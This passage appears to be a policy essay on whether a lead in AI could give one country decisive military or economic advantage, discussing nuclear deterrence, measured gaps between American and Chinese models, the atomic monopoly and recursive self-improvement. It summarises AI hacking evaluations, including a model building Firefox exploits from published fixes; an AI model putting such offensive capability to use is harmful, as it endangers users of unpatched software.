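The weaker side could prepare before an attack by building more weapons, keeping more of them on the move, and getting ready to launch on warning. China is already expanding its arsenal for its own reasons. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that it grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and could reach 1,000 by 2030. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of 1,000 warheads would leave ten.

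Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build its new systems after gaining a sufficient advantage in AI. The defender could use that time to expand its arsenal, as China did when it tripled its own in about five years. He fears that the defender would still fall behind, because each new silo would cost it more than the leader would spend to neutralise it, and because the leader could respond faster to each countermeasure. A treaty could limit satellites and interceptors, but he sees little reason for the leader to sign one that would benefit only its rival.

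*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two camps. It argues that a nuclear arsenal gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI. China probably could, since it has an AI industry. As long as the United States remained unsure of success, China could also keep strengthening its deterrent. Russia has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and army will become obsolete even though it keeps its warheads, perhaps until the state collapses as the Soviet Union did. It ranks the smaller nuclear powers as the easiest to disarm or subdue. The arithmetic above supports this ranking, though North Korea's long record of defying much stronger states suggests that economic obsolescence alone can take a very long time to bring down a nuclear power.

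Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on simple countermeasures. A defender can build tunnels and decoys without advanced AI, while the attacker has to succeed against everything at once. But they agree that the outcome depends on how fast the leader turns AI progress into military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. If AI went from below human level to far above it within months, rivals might have no time to respond. Even then, they think, the leader's own armed forces would need time to test the technology and change their plans.

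A rival can see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and has years to react, but it might never notice that the leader's software has become much better at analysing satellite images the leader already collects. A hidden improvement of this kind is the most realistic source of a brief, usable advantage. It would help the leader find missiles on trucks more than missiles on submarines, and it would not help intercept missiles the software failed to find.

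### Danger before anyone can strike

A government that fears losing its deterrent may act long before the deterrent is gone. Pimpale expects worried states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also attack satellites or threaten the rival's AI projects. Each of these steps could start an unplanned war, even if a disarming strike remained impossible.

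Past false alarms show how this could happen. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, received a call at night reporting that hundreds of missiles were coming. He was about a minute from phoning President Carter when he learned from a second call that it was an error. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from a cloud as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Both times, someone had a few minutes to learn or suspect that the warning was wrong. A state that feared losing its silos in ten minutes might remove that delay.

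Goldstein and Salib expect that a state that fears an attack on its leadership might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. Either would make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, as the Modern War Institute notes. Winter-Levy also points to smaller hazards, such as accidents with missile trucks that drive faster to avoid detection.

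Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will largely determine how recklessly it uses AI in its nuclear forces. A confident state can keep people in charge until the technology is proven, while an insecure one has more reason to automate. He suggests that this may explain why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon while senior American officials have been cautious, but he acknowledges there is too little evidence to test the theory. He also limits his analysis to AI built for specific tasks, so it doesn't cover what states would do if a rival had superintelligence.

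Horowitz expects trust in each new use of AI to pass through three periods. At first people overestimate the technology and accept its errors, a tendency known as automation bias. After some failures they trust it too little, and eventually their expectations match its performance. The first period is the most dangerous. A warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and an officer who trusted it completely would not question a false alarm as Petrov did. The same overconfidence could persuade a government that its AI had found every enemy submarine. But a reliable system that detected launches sooner would give leaders more time to think.

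Uncertainty can also restrain both sides. The Modern War Institute essay points out that a country that leads in AI has less reason to strike first if it can't tell real launchers from decoys. But its rival may not know it is unsure, especially if the leading country's officials boast that AI will give them a decisive advantage. Lalwani therefore urges governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that the first country to develop it will control.

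Horowitz recommends modest agreements that would reduce accidents without requiring trust. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Other states could make the same commitment, and rivals could warn one another about autonomous military systems in the field, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. But a state that fears an attack too fast for its leaders to answer may prefer an automatic trigger to such an agreement.

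## How long a lead is and how long it takes to turn into force

Whether a nuclear power could adapt in time depends on how long the leader stays ahead and how quickly it can build weapons with its better AI. A lead can be measured in time, capability or deployed force. A lead in time is the number of months a follower needs to catch up. A lead in capability is how much more the leader's models can do today. A lead in deployed force is the extra military strength the leader has gained from its models, in working weapons, trained units and access to enemy networks.

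A country's lead in months doesn't always match its lead in capability or military force. A twelve-month lead may be a small difference in capability if AI advances slowly that year, and a very large one if it advances fast. A country with the second-best model may also gain more force from it, by adopting it sooner or by having more drones to install it in. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends.

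### Measured gaps

Researchers usually measure a lead in time by taking a follower's newest model and finding when the best models in the world first reached the same level. Most compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the result is also a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

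Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart but came out eight and a half months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time.

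For example, Moonshot AI released the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Kimi was then about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, although Kimi was still five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's error margins for Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so a change of a point or two means little.

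CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

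The gap depended heavily on the kind of work. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. On hard hacking puzzles they were 32 and 71 percent, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from a sample of the puzzles. The American lead was largest in the long, practical tasks that matter most for military use.

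DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only about two months. Both parties have an interest in the answer, since DeepSeek sells the model and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private, so developers could not easily have trained their models on those. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from hosting companies that may run them badly. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself on cloud processors and reproduced one of the company's published scores, so eight months is probably closer to the truth than two.

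Several groups estimate that the lead in hacking is about half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese models with older American ones. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, putting it four months behind. On simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

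AISI summarises these results as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them, and says more tuning might have somewhat improved the open models' results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research group Lyptus put the gap at 5.7 months, using 291 tasks of its own. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

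A lead of half a year can still mean a large difference in capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight hacking model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. That same month, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index of model intelligence, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models. A rival that scores nearly as well on general tests may therefore be far behind in hacking, the skill that matters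 most for a short lead.

All these measurements cover past gaps, while the argument about dominance depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February, but this does not mean that a Chinese model would match April's Claude Mythos Preview by August. AISI saw an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April, and catching up with a jump may take longer than catching up with steady progress. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump. GLM-5.3 came out in August, but if Epoch counts from that date, it had reached only the level of the best models of January or February.

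The gap may also be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and to train models on the output of American ones. This is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a nine-month gap in general capability.

Secret models add uncertainty, because outside testers can compare only the models they have access to. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one a month after finishing it, releases six months apart mean a real lead of eight months. The lead would be shorter than six months if the Chinese company had waited longer than the American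 one to release its model. Anthropic says Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed, so comparisons that cover only open-weight models may miss them. A government that gets a model as soon as its developer finishes it could start military work before anyone outside knows the model exists.

### From months to capability

Tests of task length are one way to convert a lead in time into a lead in capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, models that are *L* months ahead can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. METR's data imply a doubling time of about four months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found a doubling time for hacking tasks of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

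| Time for task length to double | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| 9.8 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |

Suppose the leader's model can complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and task length doubles every four months. A follower can then complete tasks of about 5.7 hours if it is six months behind, two hours if it is a year behind, and 15 minutes if it is two years behind. The value of a long lead depends heavily on the doubling time. At the pace since 2019, a two-year lead is worth less than a one-year lead at the fastest pace in the table.

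These multiples of task length are not multiples of military power. A country whose models can handle tasks 64 times as long does not have 64 times as many missiles, and its models do not do 64 times as much work. A model that can handle two-hour tasks may be enough for a job made up of many two-hour steps, especially if people connect the steps. A small difference in capability can also decide the outcome against a particular target, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network.

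A follower can also make up some of the difference by using more computing power on each task. In the Lyptus tests, raising the token limit of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million increased its task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. Lower prices can help too. AISI found that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with Claude. But repeated attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and the leader can also use more computing power.

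### Conversion time

An AI lead turns into force quickly in software. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the finished update reaches users. In a test, Epoch AI gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the flaws and built attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model could strike while users were still waiting for the update. GLM-5.3 was also openly available and half a year behind the best models, so a laggard could use the leader's published fixes to build attacks in the same way.

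An operation against an air force takes much more than a working attack on a browser. The attacker still has to find the right networks, get inside them, test its tools and obtain political approval. But it can start on the day the model is ready, and many states already have hackers, targets and some access. Turning a lead in hacking into force could therefore plausibly take weeks in general, though attacks on isolated military systems would take longer.

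Anthropic applies the same estimate more widely. It argues that a government whose model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms can field that ability in "weeks, not years". This is believable where the machines already exist and only need new software, though commanders would want to test the software before trusting it in battle. The country with the most drones could gain the most from such an update, even if its model were not quite the best.

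AI can greatly shorten the design work for a new robot army, but companies still have to build factories and supply chains. The armed forces then need exercises to learn how the machines behave, and they need doctrine, the shared methods by which an army fights. Even the Pentagon's plan for 300,000 fairly simple drones allowed more than a year. Pimpale estimates that the much larger systems needed to threaten a nuclear arsenal would take two to five years.

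Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and needs one month to prepare its hackers. It then has about six months in which no one else can match them. If a robot army takes 30 months to build, the follower will reach the leader's current level of AI almost two years before the army is ready. To finish the army before the follower catches up, the leader would have to cut the construction time by more than three-quarters. With leads as long as those measured today, a government could therefore gain a temporary advantage in hacking but not in robot forces.

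A short lead in hacking can also end before the leader uses it, if the follower's next model finds the same flaws. This pressures the leader to act early, when it has had the least time to test its plan.

### How large a lead would be enough

Even a leader that can turn its AI into force in time may not be far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the best humans in every intellectual field, would automatically dominate the rest. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Perhaps no level would let the leader beat every rival with weaker AI, including one just a level behind, although people who favour a race seem to assume that some level would. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's models and still fail against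 one whose AI was only slightly behind. A leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why such a gap may never open. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. If strength depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, slow progress in robotics would hold the leader back. Catching up may also be easier than moving ahead if each further improvement in AI takes more resources than the last. A follower could also steal the leader's finished model, which would erase a lead in capability at once if the follower had the chips and skills to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while the fifth would stop a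 determined attack by a major state. If theft failed, the follower might sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

This argument shows that a decisive gap is harder to achieve than first place, but not how large the gap must be. The levels are illustrative, and there is no test for which of them would correspond to military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it an open question whether anyone can get far enough ahead, since better AI might find ways to train its successors much more efficiently.

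Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could be enough during an intelligence explosion, because they could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are talking mainly about the size of the capability gap, and Aschenbrenner about how quickly it could open. If task length doubles every four months, a 64-fold difference requires a two-year lead. If AI research sped up so much that task length doubled every two weeks, the same difference would require a lead of only 12 weeks.

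But the leader would then have to use its advantage within those 12 weeks, before a follower on the same path reached the same level. It could launch a cyberattack in that time but not build many factories, and its generals would have to trust a system that had replaced its predecessor two weeks earlier. The follower might be less prepared for an attack, though, since its officials would have had only weeks to understand what had changed. Aschenbrenner's short lead is therefore possible only if AI research accelerates enormously and software alone can disable the rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons.

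In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. None of them seemed to have a clear answer, and Qian concluded from the policies they favoured that they wanted the largest possible lead. Qian thinks that fear of China's other strengths, such as electricity supply and rapid adoption of technology, affects these judgements more than the measured gap does. Some of that fear is reasonable, since adoption affects how much force a country can deploy. But it also means that a government could have a long lead in time without believing that it does.

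### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted far longer than any lead now measured in AI. It began with the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 and ended 49 months later with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That is about six times as long as the eight-month gap CAISI found. The American lead in capability was total throughout, because the Soviet Union had no bombs.

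The lead in deployed force was far smaller. In his 1983 article *The Origins of Overkill*, the historian David Alan Rosenberg counted two bombs in the stockpile at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry them. Production then rose quickly, and the United States had around 170 bombs in 1949, just as its monopoly was ending. Most of the lead had passed before American industry turned the invention into a large force.

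Even the larger stockpile would not have won a war by itself. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that a completely successful attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, before he had an atomic bomb, and Washington responded with an airlift.

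The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) usefully concludes from cases like this one that a rival needs only enough power to block the leader, and can usually gain it before the leader gains enough to dominate. The Soviet Union's army in Europe already gave it that power. Wu also says the gap between the two countries was too small for American dominance. That was true of their overall military strength, but the American lead in atomic weapons could hardly have been larger.

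General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, was among the hawks who wanted to use the monopoly. In early 1946 he wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government proposed international control in 1946 without that threat, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. President Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. We can't tell how a more ruthless government would have fared. But with 13 bombs in 1947, it would have been gambling on a Soviet collapse that its own officers still did not expect in 1949.

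People who expect AI to be decisive can fairly object that atomic bombs did not design better bombs and that plutonium, unlike copies of software, was scarce. This objection is strong for hacking, where a leader would not have to spend four years building a stockpile, but much weaker for robot armies, which need factories and materials as the bombs did. During the atomic monopoly, the leader also never had a weapon that could disarm its rival, so we can't infer from that period what would happen if AI provided one.

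The United States also misjudged how long it would stay ahead. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, nearly four years earlier than estimated. It had closely copied the American design with the help of spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A president who had planned to wait for a bigger stockpile and issue an ultimatum in 1951 would have been too late.

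## What could make a lead impossible to close

The American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union could do its own research, steal some American research and build its own factories. An AI leader that wanted to stay ahead for good would have to keep rivals from catching up in a similar way. Its AI might speed up AI research so much that followers fell ever further behind, or its economy might outgrow everyone else's. The leader might also hold rivals back by cutting off their supply of chips, sabotaging their data centres or threatening them.

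### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Better models speed up this research, which produces still better models sooner. This feedback loop won't necessarily end in Good's intelligence explosion, because discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop must be to sustain itself. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the amount of new improvement each year then rises by more than 1 percent, progress speeds up by itself. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, progress continues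 at a steady exponential rate. If it rises by less, progress slows down unless developers add researchers or chips.

The same threshold determines whether the loop widens a gap between two countries. If a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly six months later and neither copies the other, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's keeps growing above the threshold, stays the same at the threshold, and shrinks towards one below it. The lead in time stays at six months in all three cases. It can grow only if the leader has something the follower will lack when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or more money.

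If anyone can rent the AI models that speed up AI research, the feedback loop helps the leader's rivals as well as the leader. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models in their own AI research. The leader could keep its best research models private, but it would lose the revenue from renting them out.

To estimate the loop's present strength, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so a given percentage rise in effort eventually yields about the same percentage rise in efficiency. They also estimate that a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. If each extra point makes research more productive by a fraction *r*, the loop sustains itself when

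1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1,

which requires *r* to be above about 0.15. In other words, a model that scores one point higher would have to make AI research 15 percent more productive.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. That works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

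A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9 percent per point, its strength is about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), so each gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.31 times as large as the original, and so on. Together, the gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original. The loop would then more than double the progress from extra staff and chips alone, but it would still need them.

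The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain behind that 9 percent is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to two times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Most combinations of these estimates put the loop below the threshold, but close enough that this might change within a few years.

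Other signs that the loop is getting stronger come mostly from companies that sell the models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic says each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

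Rapid progress alone would not prove that the loop sustains itself. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, provided enough people work in parallel and share their results. A better sign would be a series of systems in which each helps build a successor that needs less work to make the next comparable improvement.

A shortage of chips or good training data could stall the loop. Researchers have to test many ideas by training models, so even a brilliant AI researcher may have to wait for chips. AI may also improve only part of the process. If training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by nearly half, and further work on that step achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Politics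 could also slow the leader. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

Acceleration may also reach some skills much earlier than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. Hacking fits this description fairly well, because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails. A computer can't easily check whether a new robot design would survive a winter at the front. The loop could therefore widen a lead in hacking, which a state can quickly turn into force, well before it widens a lead in robot armies.

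### Whether more chips lead to better algorithms

Anthropic argues that a country with more computing power will also pull ahead in algorithms, because its companies can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Anthropic expects these improvements to speed up the search for further ones as AI takes over more of the research. To show the size of the American lead in computing power, it cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

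Anthropic credits these figures only to "an analysis". Both match the most generous case for Huawei in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which is probably the source. In the generous case, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026. In the middle case, it makes half as many, and its output is below 3 percent of Nvidia's. One passage in the article also gives about 5 percent for the generous case. McGuire was arguing against selling better chips to China, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but Anthropic chose the figure from his article that makes Huawei look stronger.

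Epoch AI reached nearly the same result by estimating how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. It expects Nvidia's output to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent within Epoch's error margins. The 4 percent figure is sound as a comparison of the two companies' output.

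China has more than 4 percent as much computing power as the United States, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million figure is about an eighth of the world's total.

China's share of the world's AI computing power could shrink if it had to rely on its own factories. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The world's stock of computing power is growing so fast that new chips soon provide most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

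Some evidence suggests that more chips lead to better algorithms. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, algorithms would improve nearly 16-fold over three years for the largest projects and 3.4-fold for small ones. A follower with few chips could copy every algorithm and still get less out of them. A shortage of chips is one of the main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but it could also help the country with the most chips stay ahead.

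Chinese models have remained within months of American ones even though their developers have far fewer chips. If computing power quickly turned into better algorithms, the gap between the models should have widened. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers evading export controls and copying American models. If that is right, the American advantage in chips will compound only to the extent that the United States can prevent both.

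Some AI companies are also pulling ahead of the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI kept that pace while the world's stock of computing power tripled every year, its share would double about every two and a half years. But investors fund much of this growth and could stop doing so.

### An economy that outgrows the others

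A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

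Davidson thinks growth might accelerate once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. Today's economies can't turn output into workers nearly as directly. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

In the simplest version of his model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

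dY/dt = *a*Y², which gives Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *a*Y₀*t*).

Here Y is output, Y₀ is starting output, *t* is time in years and *a* is a constant. If *a* = 0.03 and two economies start at sizes 1 and 0.8, the larger one at first grows by 3 percent a year and the smaller one by 2.4 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
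| 20 | 2.5 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The ratio changes little for 20 years and then rises sharply. After 33 years and four months, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible. The illustration leaves out physical limits such as energy and raw materials, and assumes the two countries share no technology.

In this example, the follower reaches every level of output eight years and four months after the leader, even though the ratio between their outputs grows very rapidly. If the leader's growth stopped at an output of 100, the follower would catch up about eight years later. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage, or make it permanent, before its growth reached a limit.

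Davidson suggests that the leading country could make its lead permanent by seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more than any rival could get on Earth. But a country with 60 percent of the world's output might be able to claim only 60 percent of those resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

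Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large, and by the same formula they could outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't literally rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73 percent of the total. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

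No country makes everything it needs, either. A country that stopped trading would have to replace foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that the leader could separate its economy gradually, accepting slower growth for a while, and that even if a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of total output. That holds only if the break hurts all sides about equally, and a country that depended on one irreplaceable foreign machine could lose much more than its rivals.

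A bloc might also hesitate to leave others behind because doing so would set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. If 51 people with equal shares of the economy can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this would deter a single country, whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away, or a bloc united by a shared ideology.

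The time it takes to build factories and machines limits how quickly a company could pull ahead. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital that has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. He originally expected capital to double about once a year after human-level AI arrived, so overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already improved itself far beyond human level.

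### How technology spreads

Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt methods that others had developed. In AI, DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had pioneered. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its performance rose with more computing power.

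Trade would spread industrial capacity as well as ideas. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by showing German companies how to build robots in their existing plants. Those robots could then help build the next generation in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many such deals, even though they would make its own citizens richer. Competing companies would lobby against the ban, and customers might turn to a rival's AI.

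Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip restrictions to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also try, and could use obedient AI to enforce the restrictions. Without such an effort, even a country far ahead in AI would give away much of its advantage through ordinary business.

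*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the idea that gradual progress must keep rivals close together. In the opposing view, as Kokotajlo summarises it, AI will spread as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, through trade and theft, while coalitions form against the frontrunner. He later acknowledged a big mistake in his original argument, but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he still saw a reasonable chance of a decisive advantage. He reasons that industrial spies had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas an AI leader could keep its ideas inside one company, and its rivals might have only a few years or months to steal them.

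Leaks may also become rarer as AI takes over the research, because fewer people would know the secrets. Suppose each person who knows them has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 63 percent if 1,000 people know them and about 2 percent if 20 do. A rival also can't place a human spy on a research team made up entirely of AI.

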